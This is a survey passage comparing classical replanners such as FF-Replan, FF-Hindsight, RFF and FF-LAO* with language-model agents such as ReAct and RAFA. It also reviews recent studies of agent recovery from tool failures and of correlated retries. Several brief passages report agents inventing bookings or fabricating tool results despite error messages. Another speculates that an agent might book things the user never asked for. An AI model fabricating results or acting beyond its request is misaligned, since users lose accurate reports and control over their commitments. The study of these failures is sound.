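Yoon and colleagues proposed two ways to improve how FF-Replan chooses actions. The simpler one, policy rollout, simulates each available action and then continues the simulation with FF-Replan until it reaches the goal or a step limit. It repeats this many times for each action and chooses the action with the lowest average number of steps.

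In the climber problem, if a run ending in death counts as the full limit of 100 steps, climbing down alone averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6 steps. Calling for help averages two steps, provided that FF-Replan uses the ladder once someone has raised it. But Thiébaux and Little's problem file still allows the man to climb down without the ladder at that point, and both ways down take one action. If FF picks the climb without the ladder, calling for help averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 100 = 41.2 steps, and the program decides to climb down alone immediately.

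Rollout is therefore only as good as FF-Replan's behavior after the first step. In triangle tireworld, the car's first move might take it to a stop with a spare. If a road leads from there back to the direct route, FF-Replan will take that road in the simulation because that way is shorter. The safe first move then appears as risky as the direct one, and longer. The program would need to look several moves ahead to detect the advantage of the longer route.

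Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 version of exploding Blocksworld and report that it improved on FF-Replan by a significant margin, though they give no figures. The prototype needs more computation than FF-Replan. With 20 available actions and 30 simulations of each, it has to run FF-Replan 600 times before every real move.

Another proposal, hindsight optimization, samples possible futures. For each one, the program fixes the outcome of every action at every time step in advance, which makes the problem deterministic, and then calls FF. Unlike in all-outcomes determinization, where FF can choose among an action's possible outcomes, FF is given the outcomes and can't change them. It can therefore use an unlikely success only in the few futures that contain it.

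The climber's survival can depend on how the program combines these plans. Yoon and colleagues suggested in 2007 that it should count the first action of each plan and choose the most frequent. In 60% of futures the climber would land safely, so the shortest plan is to climb alone. In the other 40%, the only plan that works is to call for help. If FF finds the shortest plan each time, the program chooses climbing alone, and the climber dies 40% of the time.

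A program can avoid this by estimating each action's value across all the futures instead of taking a vote. Climbing alone succeeds in 60% of the futures, while calling for help succeeds in all of them. FF-Hindsight, which Yoon, Fern, Givan and Kambhampati introduced in 2008, approximates values from sampled futures in this way, according to Pineda and Zilberstein.

The estimates are still too optimistic, because each plan uses information that won't be available when the agent acts. Suppose Ana's agent can either book an independent hotel that honors 60% of bookings, or buy a non-refundable package and then choose one of two hotels that each honor 50%. The package offers a 50% chance of a room. But if the futures fix each hotel's response separately, at least one of the two has a room in 75% of them, and the planner can always choose that one. The package therefore looks better than the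 independent hotel. Sampling more futures doesn't correct the error, because each plan still uses outcomes fixed in advance.

### Planning for some of the surprises

RFF, which won the probabilistic track in 2008, does more of its planning before it acts. It starts with an ordinary plan from FF and looks for outcomes that would lead to states the plan doesn't cover. It then plans from some of those states, and continues until the probability of leaving the covered states falls below a threshold. If a hotel is full 30% of the time, an agent using this method with a threshold of 20% would have an alternative ready before it made the first booking.

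The threshold limits how often RFF has to replan, but it doesn't distinguish correctable errors from dead ends. A threshold of 20% accepts both a plan with a 15% chance of an easily corrected error and a plan with a 15% chance of a dead end. RFF also relies on a determinized problem to compute each piece of its plan. In Pineda and Zilberstein's tests, RFF kept only the most likely outcomes and failed almost every trial of Zenotravel, which is related to Zeno Travel, because the goal was unreachable in the simplified problem.

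Pineda and Zilberstein's own method keeps some of the probabilities. They divide the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes, which a plan can include any number of times, and exceptions, of which it can include at most k. The state contains a counter that starts at k and drops by one with each exception. The planner uses the full probabilities until the counter reaches zero, then assumes that only primary outcomes can occur. The 2004 version of FF-Replan is the special case with one primary outcome for each action and k = 0.

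For the climber, k = 1 is enough. Even if the safe landing is the only primary outcome, the model now includes one fall with its true probability of 40%, so the planner has the climber call for help.

Larger values of k make plans better but slower to find. Pineda and Zilberstein measured this in a simulated car race in which the car sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. On one track with three different finish lines, planning with only the likeliest outcomes made the car take 19% to 35% more moves on average than the best policy. With k = 1, the excess fell to less than 4%, and planning was 50 to 290 times faster than with the full MDP. With k = 3, the excess fell below 1%, but for one finish line planning took longer than with the full MDP.

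All-outcomes determinization did even worse in a similar experiment, more than doubling the average number of moves. When the driver chooses not to accelerate, the car has a small chance of lurching in any direction. A planner that can choose each action's outcome may therefore produce a plan that never accelerates and relies on a series of favorable lurches to reach the finish. Little and Thiébaux's conditions do not capture this kind of failure, because the car eventually reaches the finish.

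Pineda and Zilberstein also had a program choose the primary outcomes. It tried every single-outcome determinization on the smallest problem in a domain and kept the one with the highest success rate, using cost to break ties. This took about two minutes in the worst case. For triangle tireworld, the program chose the determinization in which every move causes a flat. For Zenotravel, it chose the one in which every action succeeds, including one that works only 4% of the time. For exploding Blocksworld, it chose the one in which blocks explode when the planner puts them on the table but not when it puts them on other blocks, which steers the planner away from the riskier move.

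They combined these choices with the exception counter in a planner called FF-LAO*, which uses FF once the counter reaches zero. The table compares it with both versions of FF-Replan, with RFF and with SSiPP, a planner that uses the full probabilities but looks only a few steps ahead. Each domain had ten problems, and each planner had 20 minutes for 50 trials of each problem.

| Planner | Triangle tireworld | Exploding Blocksworld, successes in 500 trials | Zenotravel |
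|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan, single-outcome | Every trial | 187 | Almost none |
| FF-Replan, all-outcomes | Much worse on larger problems | 200 | Every trial |
| RFF | Ran out of time on the last three problems | 187 | Almost none |
| SSiPP | Much worse on larger problems | 250 | Almost none |
| FF-LAO* | Every trial | 252 | Every trial |

Triangle tireworld and Zenotravel needed only a good choice of primary outcomes. FF-LAO* solved them with k = 0, a setting that makes it essentially FF-Replan with a different determinization. In Exploding Blocksworld, FF-LAO* had no successes on seven of the ten problems with k = 0, and it needed k = 3 to reach 252 successes. Assuming one outcome for each action was not adequate there, so the planner had to account for some of the risks.

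The primary outcomes in FF-LAO* are chosen using one small problem and may not suit a larger one with a different structure. The planner also needs a finite penalty for dead ends, which Pineda and Zilberstein set at 500. A 1% risk of reaching a dead end then counts about as much as five extra actions, so the planner would accept that risk to save six. The penalty has to be chosen by hand, and a higher one would make the planner more cautious.

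Hindsight optimization achieved similar results with more computation. Over the same four domains, a later version of FF-Hindsight completed at most 1,084 of 1,200 trials, compared with 1,078 for FF-LAO*. FF-Hindsight had up to 30 minutes for each problem instead of 20, and it used more than 20 minutes in every domain except triangle tireworld. The comparison is approximate because Pineda and Zilberstein could not run FF-Hindsight and took its figures from an earlier publication.

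### A recent descendant

Researchers still build on FF-Replan. *POrTAL* combines it with tree search for robots that know the layout of a building but not where all the objects are. The program samples a possible arrangement of the objects, uses a classical planner to make a complete plan, and adds that plan to a tree of possible futures. It marks the points where the robot might see something that doesn't fit the plan, and makes further plans from those points. As the tree grows, the program compares actions by their average results over many arrangements, whereas FF-Replan commits to the most likely one.

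One of the test problems is based partly on triangle tireworld. A robot has to collect a package, deliver it to one person and report to another, in a building with two floors. Riding the elevator takes ten actions each way. FF-Replan sends the robot to wherever the next item is most likely to be, even if that means riding up, finding nothing and riding back down. The new planner needed significantly fewer steps at every level of uncertainty that its developers tested. It was allowed either 4 or 16 seconds of planning before each action, and five times as long before the first, while FF-Replan took almost no time.

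An unnecessary elevator ride wastes 20 actions, but the robot can always carry on because the experiments contain no dead ends. Every action has a predictable outcome, so the only uncertainty is about where people and objects are. The results therefore show that the planner saves steps, but not whether it can avoid dead ends. Its developers expect it to perform poorly in some domains where a robot must plan ahead to avoid them.

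One likely reason is that the program adds an action to its tree only if the action appears in at least one of its classical plans, and each of those plans is made as if the robot already knew how things would turn out. A plan in which no tire goes flat doesn't need a precaution such as collecting a spare, so that action may never enter the tree.

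## ReAct, and how far it resembles FF-Replan

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model do household and shopping tasks in text and write its reasoning between actions. The model had no planner and no formal description of its actions, only one or two solved examples in its prompt. Like FF-Replan, it acted on a guess and chose again when the guess was wrong. Neither team reported this likeness, which is inferred from how the two systems work and fits some parts of them much better than others.

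### Thoughts as a kind of action

At each step, an agent chooses an action from the set A that its environment accepts, based on its context c, which contains everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a thought. A thought is only added to the context, which becomes (c, thought) and can influence the model's later choices. It doesn't change the environment or return any information from it.

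On question-answering tasks, the model alternates strictly between a thought, an action and an observation. On longer tasks, it decides when to write a thought. Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google's PaLM-540B without training it further. They solved a few tasks by hand, typed their thoughts between the actions, and put these examples in the prompt. In the household examples, they used thoughts to break the goal into parts, mark when a part is done, pick the next part and suggest where an object is likely to be.

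### Three attempts to clean a knife

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. In one task, the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. Yao and colleagues published three runs of this task with different styles of prompt.

In the ReAct run, the model first writes that it needs to find a knife, take it, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop. It then lists places where a knife might be and decides to check them one by one. It sees no knife in the first ten places and finds one in the eleventh, on countertop 2. It takes the knife, cleans it and puts it down as planned. The game accepts every command, but six of the first ten places are closed cabinets or drawers, and the model mistakenly moves on without opening any of them.

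The failed step comes in a run with the same kind of examples but no thoughts, a method Yao and colleagues call Act. The model picks up the knife, walks to countertop 1 and tries to clean the knife there, although the sink is elsewhere. The game returns "Nothing happens." The model then tries to take a second knife, tries to take the knife it is already holding, returns to countertop 1 and tries to clean the knife again. It repeats this cycle until the run ends. The model could have recovered at any point by going to the sink.

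In the last run, the model can use its thoughts only to restate the current goal. It writes that it needs to find "a clean knife", picks up the dirty one and puts it on the countertop. The game accepts the command, but the task is not done. The model then repeatedly tries to put down a knife it no longer holds. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

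A retry would not have helped in either failed run, because repeating an ALFWorld command in the same state produces the same response. In Zeno Travel, by contrast, FF-Replan could repeat a failed boarding until it worked. The uncertainty in ALFWorld is about where things are, and an agent deals with it by looking somewhere else.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games and on 500 instructions in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. A WebShop run succeeds if the product the agent buys meets every requirement.

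| Method | Source of its skill | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One or two examples with thoughts | 71% (average 57%) | 40% |
| Act | The same examples without thoughts | 45% | 30% |
| Goal-only thoughts | Two examples with restricted thoughts | 53% (average 48%) | – |
| BUTLER | 100,000 expert runs per task type | 37% | – |
| Imitation learning | 1,012 human runs | – | 29% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | The same runs and 10,587 training instructions | – | 29% |
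| Human experts | – | – | 60% |

The main ALFWorld figures for the three prompting methods are each method's best result from six prompts, so they overstate typical performance. The average is a fairer measure of ReAct, but even with its worst prompt, ReAct succeeded on 48% of tasks, more than Act did with its best.

Failures in ALFWorld are mostly recoverable. A rejected command changes nothing, and an agent can pick up an object that it has put in the wrong place. Mistakes in WebShop are harder to recover from because buying a product ends the run, although the agent can always go back to its search results before then. One instruction was to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. Act opened the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. ReAct wrote a thought ruling out the first two results, opened the third and bought the right flavor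 and size.

The purchase is simulated, but a wrong one is a dead end within the task because the agent cannot undo it. The thought was useful because it came before the purchase. Human experts still did much better than ReAct, and Yao and colleagues observed that the experts looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

### The two systems part by part

| | All-outcomes FF-Replan | ReAct |
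|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the state | Complete after every action | Text that may describe only part of it |
| Model of what actions do | Formal preconditions and outcomes, without probabilities | Whatever the language model has learned from training and examples |
| Plan | A full sequence of actions to the goal | Optional, in words, and often partial |
| Detection of surprise | The new state is missing from the table | The model has to notice it in the text |
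| Replanning | FF plans from the new state, with no record of failures | The model writes its next thought or action with past failures in its context |
| Dead end | FF finds no plan and the program stops | No test, so the model may carry on |

ReAct resembles FF-Replan in that both act on an assumed outcome. FF-Replan requests a seat for Ana as if the airline will accept, and ReAct walks to a cabinet because the knife may be there. Neither works out in advance what to do in every possible state, and both depend on being able to correct a wrong assumption afterward.

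Before acting, ReAct can consider several possible outcomes of an action, whereas FF's plan contains only one for each action. In the climber problem, ReAct could write that climbing down alone might be fatal and that calling for help is safer, although the method does not require this. *POrTAL* points out that FF-Replan's plans do not improve with more computing time. A language model can use extra time to compare alternatives, as ReAct did with the banana chips.

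ReAct is worse than FF-Replan at detecting unexpected outcomes. FF-Replan sees the whole state, so it would detect that the knife on the countertop was still dirty. A language model has to infer the state from text, which may suggest success even when an action has failed. If a hotel's website responds to Ana's booking request with "Thank you, we will be in touch", the model may treat the message as a confirmation and never replan.

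When the model does notice a failure, its record of past steps can help by showing, for example, that it has already tried a command twice. FF-Replan's table gives the same action whenever the same state comes up, and Yoon and colleagues left breaking out of loops as a future improvement. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that web agents completed substantially more tasks when they made a new plan after exploring a site. The new plans were less like human ones than the originals, with perfect matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language. Learning about the site seems to have mattered more than matching human plans.

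A mistake can also persist because it stays in the record. In one failed ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then succeeded. They also examined ReAct's wrong answers to questions that required several Wikipedia searches and classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes runs in which the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

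This dependence on the record removes the guarantee that FF-Replan has in problems without dead ends, because that argument needs every new plan to have at least some fixed chance of working. ReAct's chance can change after every failure. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that successive attempts succeed, each given that all earlier ones failed. The probability that k attempts all fail is then

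(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₖ)

Useful error messages may raise the chance that later attempts succeed, and the agent will then do better than a planner that forgets its failures. But if the first attempt has a 50% chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next, the probability that every attempt fails never drops below about 29%, even with unlimited attempts. Results on the Wikipedia questions suggest that extra steps can have little value. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps because more did not help, and only 0.84% of its correct answers took all seven.

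The two systems differ most when they reach a dead end. Suppose Ana's agent has bought the non-refundable Tuesday seat. All-outcomes FF-Replan would find no plan and stop. A language model might also stop, and could explain the problem to Ana, which FF-Replan cannot do. But it might instead keep searching until it runs out of turns, or book something she did not ask for. The Act run shows that a model can continue for a long time without progress, even when a way out exists.

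### Acting on guessed facts

Some language-model agents are closer to FF-Replan than ReAct is. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares conservative agents, such as ReAct, with aggressive ones. A conservative agent relies only on facts it has observed, plans as far as the next subgoal and then looks again. An aggressive agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the environment rejects an action. This is close to FF-Replan's procedure, except that the agent guesses facts and FF-Replan guesses outcomes. In one version, the model writes its guesses into a formal problem file, and Metric-FF, an extension of FF, computes the plan.

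Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as a commitment, including a choice of where to look first. By this standard, ReAct's run in the knife game was not purely conservative, because the model guessed where knives are usually kept.

The experiments tested three recent models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 floor plans of nine rooms whose connections the agent could not see at first. Some aggressive agents received accurate statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the floor plans. These agents called the model about 40% less often than conservative ones and solved a similar share of problems, but the environment rejected far more of their actions. The models tended to write the statistics into the problem file as plain facts, especially those with high percentages, which in effect produced a likeliest-outcome determinization.

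A rejected move in this game leaves the agent where it was, so a wrong guess wastes only an attempt. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where failures have minor consequences and conservative planning where they have serious or irreversible ones, as in a laboratory procedure. The advice is sensible, but their experiments include no irreversible failures.

### Whether the thoughts explain the gains

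In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct's thoughts contributed little to its success. They changed the examples in the ALFWorld prompts and measured how four models performed. The table gives the success rates for some of the changes.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
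|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 28% | 45% | 23% | 57% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 47% | 62% | 43% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Guidance replaced by two failed commands | 43% | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 2% | 48% | 13% | 50% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 2% | 5% | 0% | 7% |

Moving the thoughts to the start of each example helped the three GPT models, so alternating thoughts with actions does not seem to have been essential. Using examples from another type of task made every model fail almost completely. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely imitating examples that resembled their task.

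Some of the substituted examples never show a command that the task requires, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the drop in performance. A model that has only seen objects being put down may not know the command for heating one. However, GPT-3.5-Instruct also fell from 18% to 0% on tasks of putting an object somewhere when its examples were heating tasks, which include picking up and placing an object.

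The evidence that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is weaker. Replacing them with a stock phrase cut the success rate of Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model with standard prompts, from 57% to 30%. Verma and colleagues tested Claude and GPT-4 on only 60 games each, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance, but this 27-point drop is much larger.

Adding failed commands to the examples is the change most relevant to replanning. The original examples contained no invalid commands, so they never showed the model what to do after one. Two of the GPT models improved markedly when the examples included a failed command and then continued to a solution. Adding an explanation of each failure brought no further improvement.

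Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) extended the critique to WebShop in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*. The critique probably applies less directly to current agents, which usually work from a description of each tool instead of two solved tasks. Repeating the substitution test on a current model would show whether mismatched examples still mislead it. Huang and colleagues found a tendency to treat statistics in the prompt almost as facts, which suggests that recent models can still rely too heavily on what their prompts contain.

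The critique also does little to weaken the comparison with FF-Replan, because it is about where the model's choices come from, and all of the altered prompts kept the agent loop.

### RAFA: planning ahead and taking one step

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, added explicit planning to the loop. Their system, RAFA, uses the same language model in several roles:

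1. The model proposes several actions for the current state.
2. It predicts the state that each action would lead to, and repeats the process from there to a chosen depth.
3. It estimates the value of each simulated future, and the program selects the best.
4. The program carries out only the first action of that future and records the result in a memory.
5. It discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state.

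Unlike FF-Replan, RAFA replans after every action. For stability, it does not use new records in its planning until a switching condition holds. In tic-tac-toe, one such condition is that the predicted state differs from the observed one, which is much like FF-Replan's signal to replan. In ALFWorld, the condition is 20 failures in a row.

By looking ahead, RAFA can avoid some dead ends. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. If 2, 6 and 8 are left, subtracting 2 from 8 leaves two sixes, which cannot make 24. Dividing 8 by 2 instead leaves 4 and 6, whose product is 24. RAFA can compare the results of both moves before choosing one, provided that the model evaluates them correctly. With GPT-4, it solved up to 93% of the puzzles, compared with 81% for Tree of Thoughts, which also searches over possible steps.

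On ALFWorld, RAFA completed 133 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 83. But the agents improved over a series of episodes, so RAFA's score reflects resets as well as replanning. AdaPlanner, which revises whole plans with the help of handwritten programs, was ahead in the first episode.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on RAFA's regret, which measures how much worse its policy is than the best one. If V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and Vₜ(s) is the value of the policy that RAFA follows at step t, then the regret after T steps is the expected value of

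Σ [V*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state that RAFA has reached. Under their assumptions, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. A run 100 times as long then has only about 10 times the regret, so the average loss per step shrinks. The proof covers an idealized version of RAFA. It assumes, among other things, that the language model's predictions match those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner and that planning errors are small.

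Even if the assumptions hold, the bound offers little protection against dead ends, because it compares RAFA's policy with the best policy from the state RAFA has reached. Suppose RAFA has the climber go down alone. Ignoring any discount for delay, the regret for that step is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If he falls, the best policy can't save him either, so later steps add no regret. The total stays at 0.4 however long the run lasts, even though the mistake was fatal.

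### A planner in charge of language-model agents

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, kept a conventional planner and used language-model agents to carry out its steps. Their demonstration books a trip to a conference, much like Ana's. The planner determines that the traveler needs a flight, a taxi and a hotel, and a booking agent based on the Gemma4-31B model chooses and books each one. After each booking, a monitoring program checks the result, and another language-model agent updates the planner's record of the state.

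They divide failures by the remedy. In what they call a Type I error, the agent books nothing, perhaps because it invents a booking or exceeds its limit on reasoning text, and the remedy is to retry. In a Type II error, the agent books something that does not fit the plan, so the system replans. If the agent booked a different item from the one planned, the system keeps it and plans the remaining steps around it. If the times conflict, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in, the system removes the latest booking and plans again.

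Both remedies rely on assumptions that a real booking site may not meet. A retry helps only if something can change. Daneshi and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output as repeatable as possible, so an unchanged prompt could well produce the same error. Removing a booking from the planner's record does not cancel it with the taxi company. The system can replan only if it notices the error, and Daneshi and colleagues warn that the agents reporting the state can be wrong.

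The arrangement makes it more reasonable to plan as if outcomes could be chosen, as all-outcomes FF-Replan does. A booking agent controls some outcomes, such as which hotel to choose, but not whether that hotel has a room. The system can guide the agent's choices by telling it what the plan needs later. Daneshi and colleagues note that standard planning models for uncertain outcomes do not directly capture the agent's freedom to choose.

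Daneshi and colleagues recommend plans that avoid dead ends, but the planner in their demonstration does not make such plans. Its model leaves out the traveler's budget, which is available only to the booking agent. If an early purchase leaves too little money for the rest of the trip, the system cannot recover. They propose that a future version could undo earlier bookings one at a time until the remaining items are affordable. That would help if Ana's agent had bought a refundable ticket, but not if it had bought the nonrefundable Tuesday seat.

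## Agents facing tool failures they could recover from

When a problem has no dead ends, an ideal replanner reaches the goal with probability 1, however often its actions fail. Language-model agents can do much worse. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) disabled functions that agents were using but always left another way to complete the task. All five models in the main test completed over a third fewer tasks than they did when the functions worked.

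### A second route to every answer

The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for looking up the answers. Wang and colleagues built it from an existing collection of questions paired with database queries, keeping only questions that an agent can answer in at least two ways. For example, one function returns the IDs and salaries of everyone who reports to a manager with a given first name. A second finds the manager's ID from the name, and a third finds the employees who report to that ID. An agent can use the first function alone or the other two in sequence.

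The functions have names such as "function_987", so an agent can't guess what they do. It has to search for them by description, read their documentation and write code to call them. In the test with failures, the program disables the first useful function that the agent calls. From then on, the function returns only an error message with advice to try a different one, so retrying is useless and the agent has to replan.

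| Model | Correct answers, no failures | Correct answers, one function disabled | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |

Wang and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Larger models generally answered more questions, but they were no more resilient when a function failed.

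They conclude that agents struggle to adapt to feedback, but part of the fall in scores comes from the test's design. An agent needs to find only one of the two routes when there are no failures, but it needs to find both when there is one, because the program blocks whichever it tries first. An agent that found each route with probability 46%, independently of the other, would answer 1 − 0.54², or about 71%, of the questions without failures, close to Gemini's score. With a failure, it would answer only 0.46², or about 21%. Gemini's 41% is much better, perhaps because finding one route makes the other easier to find. A large fall can therefore occur even if the agent reads the error message and tries to follow its advice.

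### Finding the other route

The argument for FF-Replan assumes that the planner always finds a plan if there is one. Finding one was the agents' main difficulty. In 57% of Gemini's failed runs with a disabled function, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 26%, the function appeared but the agent didn't use it. The agent tried the right function but gave up before using it correctly in only 6% of the failures.

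Agents did better when they had fewer functions to search through. In one experiment, the prompt listed every function the agent needed, along with some irrelevant ones. With three functions in the list, Qwen 2.5 did only slightly worse when one of them failed. With about 81, it answered fewer than 40% of the questions after a failure. As the list grew from 3 to 81 functions, Gemini's failures rose from 211 to 510, and the share in which it overlooked a correct function rose from 33% to 55%.

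Successful runs tended to be shorter than unsuccessful ones, so more turns did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also gave agents some questions with no useful functions. Llama 3.3 often stopped before its turns ran out, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally continued. FF can search a formal model exhaustively and prove that no plan exists, but an agent searching thousands of functions by description has no such proof and must judge when to stop.

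Exploration can improve an agent's next plan, as it did in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, which tested web agents on 104 tasks on live websites. The model divided each task into subgoals and attempted them in order. If it repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could make one new plan, either keeping the completed part of the old plan or starting afresh. The new plans worked better, even though they were less like human plans.

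For plans written in a formal planning language, the share of human steps missing from the model's plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. This may overstate the mismatch with human plans, because the model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it kept the old plan, so completed steps could count as missing. Replanning also gave the agent more chances to act, which may explain some of the improvement.

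Even with plans based on human annotations, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often failed to turn a sensible subgoal into the right clicks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse at carrying out subgoals and gained little from replanning.

### Knowing what has happened

Unlike FF-Replan, an agent may not notice that an action has failed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, including travel booking and file management. The six models tested, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault. Instructing the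 models to check each result made no difference.

Each fault occurred only once and later calls worked, so the agents could always recover. Kraishan counted a recovery if the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. When the tool layer reported that a tool was unavailable, the recovery rate fell to 39.9%. An agent that believed the message had little reason to retry, even though a retry would have worked. In *Hell or High Water*, by contrast, agents were right to believe the message.

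The other faults had no clear effect on recovery, even when agents often missed them. A tool that returned a wrong value had still done its work correctly, so a run could end in the right state by luck. Agents can still respond badly to an error they notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes made up results even with the error message in their context.

### Returning to an earlier state

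Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A wrong click can change something that the screen does not show, such as a settings file. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied whether these agents could return to the state they were in before a mistake. They count a recovery as successful if the screen looks almost identical to the earlier one and the same later actions lead to the same result. Their test works as follows:

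1. Record a run in which the agent completes a task. Replay its actions three times, and keep the run only if the task succeeds every time.
2. Replay the run up to a chosen step, then have the same model deliberately go off course.
3. Give the agent a limited number of steps to recover.
4. Compare the screen with the earlier one, replay the rest of the original actions, and check whether the task succeeds.

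In one version, the agent continued its task without being told to go back. With up to two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 18%. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, did so in less than 1%. With up to ten steps, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.4 fell to 6% and 5%.

Recovery is less likely with more steps, probably because the test counts an agent as failing if it corrects its mistake and then continues past the earlier state. These figures measure how often agents return to that state, which is a stricter standard than whether they can still finish the task. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu on a hotel's website may be able to book the room without returning to the previous screen.

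When Bang and colleagues told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, the recovery rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. This suggests that the models have some ability to recover that they rarely use unprompted. Models trained specifically for computer use improved less, and no model recovered every time.

On 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, Bang and colleagues restored a state from partway through the failed run and let the agent continue. This succeeded more often than a full reset, especially when the agent had only a few attempts. When agents had to restore the state themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs of each, these differences could be due to chance.

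Failed recoveries can also mislead the agent about its situation. In one run, a terminal window covered the document after an attempted recovery, but the agent scrolled down to look for a font as if the font menu were still open.

### When retries fail together

Agents also repeat mistakes. In the web-agent study, 34.2% of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 10.4% of its failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. In one run, the agent tried and failed three times to select a theme park from a menu, reopening the menu between attempts. Kraishan found that exact repetition was rare, but after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

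Reflexion (2023) was an early attempt to break such patterns. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a lesson and starts again with it in its prompt. This relies on the benchmark to reset the task, an option Ana's agent does not have, and on the lesson identifying the real mistake. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* cites a test in which Reflexion was less robust than plain ReAct under several kinds of disruption at once.

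Even with a perfect reset, failures tend to recur because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its first attempts. If every task has a 50% chance of success, ten independent attempts at a task will all fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent still succeeds on half of its first attempts, but the probability that ten attempts at a task all fail is now

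½ × 0.1¹⁰ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 17%

Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would both fail 25% of the time, and three would all fail 12.5% of the time. The ten attempts are therefore equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

A first failure suggests that the task is hard. In this example, an attempt after one failure succeeds 18% of the time, or 36% as often as a first attempt. *RetryRoute* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image editing, where retries succeeded 17% to 53% as often as first attempts. Switching to another model often worked better.

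*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of independent attempts that k correlated attempts are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts at the same task. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same. In the example, ρ is 0.64, so by the formula ten attempts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The exact figure is about 2.5, so the formula is only a rough approximation.

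Recent models show the same effect. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single attempts. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 99.99% of the time. The actual figure was 87%, less than the 90% expected from two independent attempts. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, and each model had five to eight tasks that it never fully completed.

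These results don't contradict the argument for replanning, which requires some minimum chance of success from every state the planner can reach. An average over many tasks doesn't establish that minimum for any one task. If a task depends on something the model consistently gets wrong, every attempt may have almost no chance of success.

A different model often shares the weakness, though not always. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 280 series of requests. When two models both failed in a series, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% that would be expected if the positions were independent. In nineteen series, every model failed all eight of its attempts.

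Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. *RetryRoute* warns that many attempts by a weak model will produce some bad results that pass an imperfect check, so a system should trust a result that passes after many attempts less than one that passes early.

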